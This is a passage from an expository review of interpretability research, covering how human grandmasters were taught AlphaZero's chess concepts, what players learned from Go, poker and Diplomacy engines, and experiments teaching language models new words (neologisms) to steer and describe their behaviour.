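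Researchers can also test a description by changing the activation and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when Opus 4.6 was about to end a poem with "rabbit". In the description, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and changed related words, then steered the model with the resulting difference in activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. When they couldn't observe the truth directly, such as whether a model believed it was being tested, they made the situation more or less realistic and checked that the descriptions changed in the expected direction.

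A model can also report on one of its own features without naming it. Researchers could inject the blood-sample feature and ask the model which of several new samples the feature resembles. They could give another model the same question and samples without the injection, to see how well it does by guessing.

Researchers could first try all these tests on a small model trained to use an invented rule that has no English word, because they would know the right answer. If the model's descriptions kept replacing the rule with the same familiar concept, they could measure how often the rule and the concept gave different results.

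## Teaching people a concept that only the model has

When no existing word fits a model's concept, people may still learn it from examples, much as children learn to recognise dogs without a definition. Researchers have mostly tried this with board games, where programs play far better than people and the program's move can serve as the answer to each problem.

### AlphaGo's move 37

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround more territory than their opponent. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. Players learn to do this only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who was with the DeepMind team in Seoul, recalls that some players thought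 AlphaGo's operator had made a mistake. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply.

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its shoulder hit on the fifth line. But AlphaGo may have found the move with familiar ideas, by calculating further ahead than people do. DeepMind staff watching in London spent the next hour or two discussing what its plan could be. Players who want to use the idea also need to know when else a shoulder hit on the fifth line is good, and they can't learn that from one example.

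### Finding concepts in AlphaZero's choices

Schut and colleagues studied the chess program AlphaZero, which combines a network that judges positions with a search through possible continuations. Earlier researchers had looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that people already had. Schut and colleagues instead started from the program's own preferences, without human labels, and looked for groups of positions in which a single concept explained its choices.

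For a given position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero chose and a worse line that it had considered. If a concept explains the choice, the concept should be more present throughout the chosen line. They therefore looked for the vector *v* with the smallest total size, |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*v*ₙ|, such that

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*.

Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the list of activations after *t* moves of the chosen line, and *z*ₜ⁻ is the same for the worse line. Keeping the total size small favours sparse vectors, which use few activations. A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so in practice the chosen line has to score higher than the worse one by some margin.

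Suppose there are three activations and two steps. Subtracting the worse line's activations from the chosen line's gives (2, 0, 1) at the first step and (2, 1, −1) at the second. If the margin is 1, the smallest vector is (½, 0, 0). It gives no weight to the second activation, which doesn't differ at the first step, or to the third, whose difference changes sign.

When a plan is good because of what it prevents, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues also added worse lines that branched off later, to rule out vectors that fitted one comparison by chance. They searched positions where two late-training versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, because those positions were more likely to involve something it had learned late.

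Prototypes of the concept are other positions in which the same vector favours AlphaZero's line at every step. In one, most players would press an attack on the exposed enemy king with a rook, but AlphaZero pulls its queen back and moves its forces to the other side of the board. This plan is slow, but it is the only one that keeps the advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the board, and warn that such labels oversimplify.

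### Whether another network can learn the concept

One of the layers Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 activations, so many different vectors can satisfy the comparisons from one position. Some of these vectors represent familiar ideas, and others work only for that position. The researchers used two filters to remove both kinds.

The first filter was whether a concept could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that had learned chess but seemed to lack the concept. The researchers chose the latest version whose preferred move matched the finished AlphaZero's on fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. They trained this student to imitate the finished version's move preferences on some prototypes, then tested it on others.

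Any lesson from a stronger player might help, so the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students taught with prototypes improved more than these students on new prototypes of the same concept. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the prototype-taught students reached a level that would have taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 further steps of ordinary training. They also improved more on random positions, so the prototypes taught them something useful beyond the concept.

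This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute that figure to the 20% rule for choosing a student, so it doesn't measure how many concepts a student tried and failed to learn.

### Whether the concept is new to people

The second filter, novelty, compares AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. Schut and colleagues ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from *k* of the human directions, and again from *k* of AlphaZero's. The novelty score is

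(error using human directions) − (error using AlphaZero's directions).

If the errors were 0.30 and 0.22, the score would be 0.08. They kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

They chose which layers to search by comparing ranks. The rank of a set of activation lists is the number of independent directions needed to build all of them. For example, three arrows drawn on a sheet of paper have a rank of at most 2.

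| | Human games | AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the network | 730 | 728 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 |

At layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games span about 5% more directions than those from human games, although the inputs have almost the same rank. This suggests that, at least as AlphaZero's network represents them, its games contain some patterns that human games lack. But the 412 extra directions aren't a count of new concepts, because a direction counts in full even if the activations barely vary along it, and human games may contain directions that AlphaZero's lack.

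Both comparisons also measure what happens in games, not what players know. A grandmaster may understand an idea that opponents rarely allow, and its absence from human games would make it look new. The concept vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so they might fit AlphaZero's directions slightly better anyway, which would also bias the novelty score.

### The test with four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The puzzles had no labels showing which concept they illustrated.

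The paper's figure of 36 to 48 puzzles per person includes the repeats in the second phase, so each person saw only about 24 to 32 different puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

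The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gives the fourth grandmaster's later score as 44%, which would be 7 out of 16. The published table lists 7 out of 15, which would make the gain 9 percentage points, but still shows it as 6.

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make luck a very unlikely explanation, but that figure looks too small. Thirteen whole-number changes that follow this pattern and add up to 11 must have a standard error of at least 0.32. At 0.32, chance alone would produce an average change this large about 2% of the time, and more often if the gains were less even. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

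### One concept that a grandmaster seemed to learn

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one of the first four, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop further, to attack a knight, and this tempted the opponent to chase the bishop away with a pawn. The bishop then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The position was the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that the opponent had moved a pawn that helped protect the king.

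That difference allowed AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen a few moves later. Players usually value a queen at 9 points, and AlphaZero got only a knight and a bishop for it, worth 6 together. It had the advantage after the sacrifice, but would have been losing if the enemy pawn had still been on its old square.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice beside its own king. Players usually avoid opening lines near their own king. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but the pawn advance "not natural".

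It is hard to say what the two plans have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that both exploit an opponent's weakness to reach a long-term goal, often by improving the placement of the pieces. Many ordinary chess plans fit that description, so it can't be the whole concept. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a piece are also familiar ideas, so the new part may be the positions in which AlphaZero combines them. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero and people may differ less in the ideas they have than in where they apply them.

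Five of the concepts brought no improvement, perhaps because the puzzles in the third phase were harder or a grandmaster overthought them. Some concepts may also be hard to learn from four examples. One grandmaster called AlphaZero's solution to a puzzle a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

### Learning the concept or learning to choose like AlphaZero

The final puzzles were new, so the grandmasters couldn't have solved them by repeating memorised moves. The preprint also describes marking a correct move as wrong if the reasoning behind it was wrong, which reduces the concern about lucky guesses. But the grandmasters could have learned something more general than the 13 concepts.

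Suppose each of 12 puzzles has one obvious move and one odd-looking move, and AlphaZero chooses the odd one in 8 of them. A player who always picks the obvious move scores 4. After a lesson full of odd moves, the player might switch to those and score 8 without learning why any of them work. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level already search for non-obvious moves. Their reply is reasonable, but the four grandmasters together solved only 11 more puzzles than before, and a small change of habit could account for much of that gain.

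The study had no comparison group of grandmasters. The student networks had a comparison group trained on random positions, which also improved, though less. A similar control for people would be to teach some players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. Because there are so few players at this level, researchers could instead teach concept A to one player and concept B to another, then test both players on both concepts. If each player improved mainly on the concept they had studied, they probably learned something specific, whereas equal improvement on both concepts would more likely come from a change of habit.

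Counting only AlphaZero's move as correct is also an imperfect test of whether a grandmaster has learned the concept. A grandmaster might understand the concept and choose another sound move, or find AlphaZero's move for a good reason unrelated to the concept.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test, in which people predict the value of the machine's concept for new examples. In chess, one could show a player two lines from the same position and ask which has more of the concept. The test should include pairs where AlphaZero prefers a line for some reason other than the concept. A player who had only learned to pick the line AlphaZero prefers would get those pairs wrong.

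Hewitt and colleagues read the AlphaZero study as showing that the concepts were "alien, but learnable". The study gives some evidence for both, but Schut and colleagues had already removed more than 98% of the candidate concepts, partly by checking whether another network could learn them. Because the remaining concepts weren't a random sample, success on eight out of 13 is weak evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

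*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) considers a more optimistic view, that people can understand any AI concept given the right explanation and enough time and memory. Even if that is true, a chess player has limited time to apply the concept during a game.

### Explaining engine moves in words

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) try to put the ideas behind a chess engine's moves into words. Their method, BinProp, uses a language model to propose motifs, which are short programs that check whether a position has some property. It keeps a motif if the property is more than one percentage point more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones, and if the motif doesn't overlap too much with one it already has. To explain a move, it picks motifs that tend to hold after that move but not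 after a weaker one.

Press and Golubev test each motif on 24 unseen positions. Eight follow the good move, eight follow the weaker one, and eight are near misses, in which the good move was played but a later mistake lost the advantage. A motif's score is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. This exposes explanations that fit by accident. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the good positions from the bad ones but was also true of a near miss. The average score was 3.1% when they simply asked Claude Fable 5 for motifs and 29.6% when they used BinProp.

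Near misses would also improve the test for grandmasters, because a player who had only learned to prefer odd moves would choose them even where they fail.

Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with those from direct prompting and preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval (48.5% to 70.9%) includes 50%, so there may be no real preference. The players only judged the explanations, so we don't know whether learning from them would improve anyone's play.

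Many of the motifs use familiar ideas, such as being ahead in material or having a safer king, but a few are unusual. One, from Claude Opus 5, compares the share of each side's legal moves that risk losing the moved piece, and holds when the opponent's share is at least 12 percentage points higher. A chess player can understand this definition immediately but could hardly work out the percentages during a game. The motifs also may not match the engine's own concepts, because BinProp doesn't use the engine's activations.

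### What players have learned from engines

Go players have had longer to learn from machines than the four grandmasters did. *Computers and chess masters* describes research that found the quality of players' moves was roughly stable until a strong free engine appeared in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved most. Players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the engine, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The AlphaZero study lacked this kind of comparison, though army service may have affected the soldiers' play in other ways.

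*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* also cites evidence of more new openings in human games between 2018 and 2021. But better moves don't show that players acquired the engines' concepts, since players can memorise an opening without knowing why it works. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* suggests that copying is part of why players' moves have come to match the engines'.

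Silver gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. It rediscovered the standard sequences that people play in the corners of the board, then dropped some in favour of its own. Professionals now study and play the new sequences, which could involve either copying or understanding. To show understanding, they would have to respond well when an opponent departs from the sequence.

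People find some of the engines' choices hard to use even when they know them. *When AI Becomes Routine* (2026) quotes a Korean Go commentator who says that one line would raise the winning chance to 55%, but "a human cannot really play it that way".

Poker players seem to have learned when to use a kind of bet they already knew. In 2017, the program Libratus beat top professionals while making enormous "overbets", sometimes about $10,000 when the pot held $100. Good players had mostly avoided such bets because they associated them with bad players. Noam Brown, who led the team behind Libratus, says in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games. An overbet works only in the right situations and with the right mix of strong hands and bluffs, so betting more isn't enough.

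Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy, gives the clearest account of learning a concept this way. Players control European powers in the years before the First World War, and they usually defend their home territory first. The program Diplodocus often abandoned vital territory to take areas that were easier to defend. It once gave up all of England, then recovered to finish in an extremely strong position. Zijlstra now thinks in terms of "safe areas", mainly Scandinavia and Iberia. When attacked, he heads for them instead of protecting his home, and he chooses allies who will let him reach them.

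Zijlstra has not adopted everything the program does. When Diplodocus played Germany, it built a navy and relied on France not to attack. He thinks this would probably improve his average result, but he finds the risk uncomfortable and doesn't play the full opening. He can therefore say what the idea is, use it in new situations and decide when not to follow the program, which he couldn't do if he were only copying moves. This is one player's own account, though, and Diplodocus had learned partly from human play.

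### Teaching outside games

There seems to be no equally well-documented case outside games of people learning a concept that only a model had. The closest experiments teach concepts that people already have. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), an image network helped people learn to tell apart similar bird species, which ornithologists had defined long before. The network marked a region of one photograph, such as the neck or beak, and a matching region in a photograph of another species. If the first region had looked like the second, the network's prediction would have shifted towards the other species. People who saw these comparisons as well as ordinary examples identified birds better than those who saw only the examples.

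The computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a standard for this kind of teaching in 1988. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a weak machine learner only improves its own predictions, while an "ultra-strong" one also teaches people what it has learned and measurably improves their performance. The improvement has to exceed what people could achieve on their own. The AlphaZero study didn't test this, because no grandmaster studied the puzzles without AlphaZero's solutions.

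*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared three ways of teaching people a strategy for choosing which examples to learn from. One group taught themselves, another read explanations produced with language models, and a third read short explanations by an expert. The language models' explanations weren't good enough to teach the strategy, and automatic measures of their quality poorly predicted how much people learned.

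Testing is also slower outside games. A chess engine can check a grandmaster's answer within seconds, but doctors who learn a model's way of predicting illness might have to wait years to find out whether their predictions have improved.

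## New words for a model's concepts

People who have learned one of a model's concepts from examples still need a name for it. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people should coin new words, or neologisms, instead of borrowing the nearest familiar word. Some would name machine concepts that people need to learn, and others would name human concepts that people want a model to follow.

### The case for new words

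When people read a familiar word, they may assume it refers to the concept they already know. Hewitt and colleagues would give OpenAI's sentiment neuron a label like "sentiment-M", with M for machine, as a reminder that its concept overlaps with the human one but isn't identical to it. They think this would counter researchers' tendency to see human-like things in networks. That is plausible, but they report no experiment on whether people assume less when they read a new label. People might also drop the "M" in conversation.

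New words also save time. The Dutch word *gezelligheid* means a kind of warmth and cosiness, often in company, which would be tedious to spell out every time.

A word can also combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". Suppose a model's concept of a good answer matches ours, except that longer answers count as better. If we had a word for this concept, we could ask for an answer that is good in the model's sense but short.

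Hewitt and colleagues expect words that are too narrow or too broad to be filtered out through use. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would almost never be useful, while "thing" applies to so much that a hearer learns very little from it. Some filter is necessary because a sparse autoencoder can have far more features than anyone could learn new words for.

### Objections to new words

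One objection to new words is that English already has enough, since people often explain a new concept by combining familiar words, as "a chair with arms" explains *fauteuil*. Hewitt and colleagues accept that any concept may have such a description, but reply that repeating it would be cumbersome, like having to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one. New words are therefore more a convenience than a necessity, though a large convenience for anyone who uses the concept often.

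Whether a model's concepts can always be described in words is partly an empirical question. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into English and back, can help assess how much of an activation the English preserves. If the lost part contains concepts, coining names for them wouldn't explain them.

Hewitt and colleagues argue against the view that a complete map of a model's mechanisms would make new words unnecessary. They say such a map would become unmanageable as models grow, and that mapping all the connections in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* wasn't enough for biologists to understand it. The comparison is imperfect, because a wiring map leaves out much of how each cell behaves, while researchers can read and change every number in a network. Still, researchers already have the full calculation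 behind each of a model's answers, and few would call that an explanation. A usable map would also need labels for its parts, which someone would have to choose.

Some researchers aim for an exact account of a network with as little abstraction as possible. Hewitt and colleagues ask what level of detail that would be, since one could describe a network's layers, its individual units, the computer code, the silicon chip or its atoms. This is a good objection to avoiding all abstraction, but few people want to do that. A more moderate critic could say that broad words sometimes leave out details that matter. For example, a single word for the "clock" and "pizza" methods of adding numbers, which give the same answers, wouldn't help us predict what happens when someone removes most of a network's circles.

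Hewitt and colleagues also reject the objection that larger models will come to share our concepts anyway. But they accept that naming a concept is different from understanding it. Go players could call AlphaGo's famous shoulder hit a "thirty-seven" and discuss it for years without knowing when to play one. Borrowing an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, they suggest that new words work best for concepts just beyond what people already understand, which people can learn with some help. They see the AlphaZero study's choice of world champions as an example. A new word also doesn't guarantee that an explanation reflects what the model does. They would count a word as a success if people could use it to communicate something useful, such as what kind of answer they want.

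### Teaching a model a new word

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and starts by looking up a list of numbers for each one. This list is the token's embedding. Everything the model does with a word begins from its embedding, so researchers can give the model a new word by adding one embedding. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, did this as follows:

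1. They froze the model, so that training could not change any of its existing numbers.
2. They added a new word and copied its starting embedding from an unrelated word, such as "accurate" or "single".
3. They collected questions and added a request such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" is the new word. The model sees only the new embedding, not the spelling.
4. They paired each question with a response that showed the concept and an ordinary response that did not.
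5. They adjusted the new embedding, and nothing else, to make the first kind of response more likely.

If *e* is the new embedding, *x* a question that includes the new word, *y*⁺ the response that shows the concept and *y*⁻ the ordinary one, training looks for the *e* that minimises the average of

*L*(*x*, *y*⁺, *y*⁻) = −log *σ*(*β*(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻)) − log *σ*(*βr*⁺).

Here *r*⁺ is the logarithm of how many times more likely *y*⁺ has become since training began, and *r*⁻ is the same for *y*⁻. The function *σ* maps any number to between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how strongly the loss responds to changes. The first term rewards a growing preference for *y*⁺ over *y*⁻. Alone, this term could fall even if both responses became less likely, as long as *y*⁻ dropped further. The second term prevents this by rewarding a higher probability for *y*⁺.

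Suppose *β* is 0.2. At the start, both *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are zero and the loss is about 1.39. If *y*⁺ becomes 148 times more likely and *y*⁻ 148 times less likely, then *r*⁺ is 5, *r*⁻ is −5 and the loss falls to about 0.44.

The model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent. In an earlier trial, Hewitt and colleagues taught a word for varied responses to a version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, and asked the model to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without the word, it nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. The new word made the guesses much more varied.

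### How well the new words worked

The main experiments used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model. For each of seven concepts, a stronger model wrote responses to 700 questions while following an English instruction such as "Be as concise as possible." Hewitt and colleagues used three responses per question for training and tested the new words on 100 other questions.

They measured how much of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training responses each word closed:

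(score with the new word − usual score) / (training score − usual score).

Gemma's answers usually had 42.9 sentences, while the training responses for the "single sentence" concept had 1.2. A word that brought the average down to 2.0 sentences would therefore close 98% of the gap. The table also gives results for Gemma's attempts to explain the new words:

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
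|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

Scores above 100% mean that Gemma went further than the training responses. The new word for long answers was the one clear failure. With it, Gemma averaged roughly 1,040 words per answer, compared with 778 normally and 1,512 in the training responses.

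The method also worked for narrower concepts, such as references to islands. On four of five such concepts from AxBench, a standard test of ways to steer models, the new word did about as well as spelling out the concept.

A word trained in only one sentence worked less well in others. On five of the seven concepts, the new words closed 101% of the gap in the original request, but 75% across a range of requests that used one new word and included other phrasings. Training with several phrasings raised the 75% to 96%, and raised the score for requests that combined two new words from 52% to 76%.

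Stronger models may not need a new embedding. When the researchers put ten examples of a concept in the prompt instead, Gemma closed 46% of the gap on average, but Gemini-2.5-Flash closed 96%.

### Asking the model what a word means

Gemma's training included no descriptions of the concepts, but the model could often give some description of them. When asked what responses the "wrong answer" word produces, it described truncated or meaningless answers that were "like a digital shrug". Hewitt and colleagues call this self-verbalization.

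Such a description could be a guess, so the researchers tested it by plug-in evaluation, which replaces the new word in the request with the model's description and checks whether the answers change in the same way. If "Give me a ~short answer" and "Give me a precise answer" both shorten the answers by the same amount, "precise" passes the test as a description of "~short".

The long descriptions closed 83% of the gap, but Gemma didn't produce them alone. Gemma answered 12 questions about each word, and Gemini-2.5-Flash turned the answers into one instruction. Gemini could therefore use clues in Gemma's writing style as well as the content of its answers. For example, Gemma's answers about the "like" word were full of "like", and Gemini's instruction recommended using it often. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini picked up on this habit.

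A description can also pass the test without matching the concept. For the "wrong answer" word, the training responses came from an instruction to give factually wrong or fatally flawed answers. Gemini's instruction told the model to reply with random words or strings of characters and to avoid complete sentences. That instruction scored 127%, higher than the new word, because gibberish also counts as a wrong answer. A stricter test would check whether a judge could distinguish answers produced with the new word from answers produced with the description.

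The first synonyms closed only 25% of the gap on average. Nearly half of that came from "statement", which worked well for single-sentence answers, while the other six averaged 15%. Some sensible synonyms failed. For example, asking for a "detailed" answer made Gemma's answers slightly shorter than usual, at 733 words.

Many of the synonyms resemble the word that supplied the starting embedding. The "like" word started from "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". These lists may therefore partly reflect the starting word rather than the training.

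### What a "lack answer" is

*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes an early experiment in which researchers taught Gemma a word for single-sentence answers and asked it for ten synonyms. Gemma replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its list included "no", "absence" and "lack". The researchers had hoped for something like "short" or "concise" and took this for a negative result.

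The researchers then added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini-2.5-Flash had never learned the new word, but its median fell from 37 sentences to 4. When they asked Gemma for a tiramisu recipe this way, the instructions were "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Asking for a single-sentence answer in plain English didn't produce the same terse tone, so in that respect "lack" described the new word better than the researchers' own name for it.

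Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people see as unrelated to the new word but that has a similar effect on the model. People and models probably use "lack" alike in sentences such as "the soup lacks salt", but in this request it works as a word for brevity, which isn't what it means to people. Someone who read Gemma's list might make a silent reinterpretation, deciding that the new word meant answers with something missing and not noticing the mistake. The researchers nearly made the different mistake of dismissing a synonym that worked.

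It is less clear how alien this use of "lack" is. The study didn't ask people for "a lack answer", and some of them might also have replied briefly. Other words had similar effects on Gemma:

| Request | Average sentences |
|---|---|
| No extra request | 42.9 |
| "Record answer" | 42.8 |
| "Text answer" | 17.7 |
| "Lack answer" | 15.8 |
| "Statement answer" | 7.0 |

The result for "record" shows that not every odd request shortens the answer. But "text" worked almost as well as "lack", and "statement", which people can more easily connect with a single sentence, worked better.

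The models might also have read "lack" as a misspelling of "laconic", which means using few words. Hewitt and colleagues note that the two words share no tokens, which is some evidence against this explanation. But Papernotes' *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, a summary of the published version, reports that "lack" also shortened GPT-5's answers, from 29 sentences to 5.5, and that GPT-5 sometimes mentioned "laconic". If the misspelling explanation is right, at least some models were using an ordinary human concept under the wrong name.

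Gemma's explanation of its list was wrong, because the new word isn't Ancient Greek. A model can therefore suggest a word that works but give a false reason for including it.

### Words for concepts that people did not choose

People chose all seven concepts in the main experiment and could already describe them in English. The experiment was a good test of the method because the researchers knew what the new words should mean, but it couldn't reveal a concept that people lacked. At best, Gemma's descriptions would recover the instructions behind the training responses.

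Hewitt and colleagues came closer to a machine concept with a word for answers that a Gemma model itself scored as good. The model wrote several answers to each question and scored each one. Training then used the highest-scoring answer as the example to follow and the lowest-scoring one as the example to avoid. People chose quality as the criterion, but the model's scores determined which answers counted as good.

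When the researchers used the new word to ask for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe, the model gave an effusive, richly worded answer. When they asked for an "extremely not good" one, it refused, on the grounds that unsafe ingredients could cause harm. It scored its "extremely good" answers 3.8 out of 5 on average and its "extremely not good" ones 3.2, and tended to give almost anything a 4. It often gave refusals its lowest scores, so the word may partly mean "answers the question".

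In the later study, Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma a new word for "likely" answers, meaning those to which a stronger model, Gemini, gave a higher average probability than to a reference answer. Gemma could judge "good" answers for itself, but it could learn which answers were likely under Gemini only from examples. With five examples in the prompt, 28% of Gemma's answers were likely by this measure, compared with 67% when it used the new word.

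The researchers taught this word together with words for short answers and for answers with more numbers in them. The results for some of the requests show how closely "likely" and "short" were connected:

| New words in the request | Short answers | Likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 74% | 72% |
| Likely | 63% | 67% |
| Numerical | 5% | 10% |
| Numerical and likely | 4% | 24% |

In the last two rows, adding "likely" to a request for numbers more than doubled the share of likely answers without making more of them short. Gemma had therefore learned something about what Gemini finds likely besides shortness. The first two rows alone don't show this, because asking for a short answer produced likely answers slightly more often than asking for a likely one. The experiment measured only whether Gemma could follow the word, so it doesn't show whether people could work out what else it meant.

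Researchers could also start from an unlabelled feature, collect pairs of responses to the same question in which only one response strongly activates the feature, and train a new word on the difference. If no English description changed the model's answers in the same way as the new word, that would be some evidence that people have no concept matching the feature. Researchers would still need to rule out poor descriptions, perhaps by testing whether people who learned the word from examples could sort new responses.

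### Replications and extensions

In December 2025, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on another small model, Mistral 7B. They trained one word for answers of under 50 words and another, "~kidmode", for answers suited to schoolchildren. Each word added only 4,096 numbers to the model. They compared the new words with the plain English instructions that had produced the training responses:

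| | New word | Plain instruction | Both new words together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 95.5% | 94.8% | 84.5% |
| Answers for children | 69.2% | 85.7% | 23.4% |

The percentages again show how much of the gap each request closed. The new words worked, but plain English worked about as well for short answers and better for answers aimed at children. This supports the objection that existing words are enough, at least for concepts that already have a clear English description.

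The synonyms were also more ordinary. Mistral gave "brief" and "succinct" for the first word, and "childlike" and "simple" for the second. For "~kidmode", it sometimes invented words, such as "poornessily". Park and colleagues think these may have been attempts at the new word itself, which Hewitt and colleagues had blocked in their experiments.

Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, trained a new word on definitions instead of example responses. They collected 20 paragraphs about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a model, and replaced "hallucinations" with the new word throughout. They then asked Llama 3.1 8B 1,000 factual questions:

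| Instruction | False answers | No answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 46.2% | 25.1% |
| Produce the new word's concept | 31.2% | 52.3% | 16.5% |
| Avoid the new word's concept | 21.9% | 60.5% | 17.6% |
| Avoid "hallucinations" | 19.1% | 65.4% | 15.5% |

The model learned enough from the definitions to respond in opposite ways to the two instructions that used the new word. But telling it to avoid the concept mostly made it answer fewer questions, and using the ordinary word in the instruction had much the same effect. This approach is also a poor fit for concepts that only a model has, because someone must first write the definitions.

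For a model, a familiar word can stand for practical knowledge that a definition leaves out. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) gave several models three worked examples of XOR, a logical operation that outputs 1 when two inputs differ and 0 when they match. Adding the name "XOR" improved the models' answers much more than adding a description of the rule. For the opposite operation, XNOR, neither the name nor a description helped. "XOR" is about 15 times as common in print as "XNOR", so the models had probably seen it in use far more often.

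Berthon and colleagues then trained new words for skills and tested whether the words could be combined. Some tasks changed a string of digits in several steps, such as adding 1 to each digit of 4165 and sorting the result to get 2567. Separately trained words worked together without further training, both on these tasks and on a test of combining language skills. Mistral had performed poorly with two separately trained words, but Berthon and colleagues had mixed each new skill with others during training, which may have taught the model to use the word in combination.
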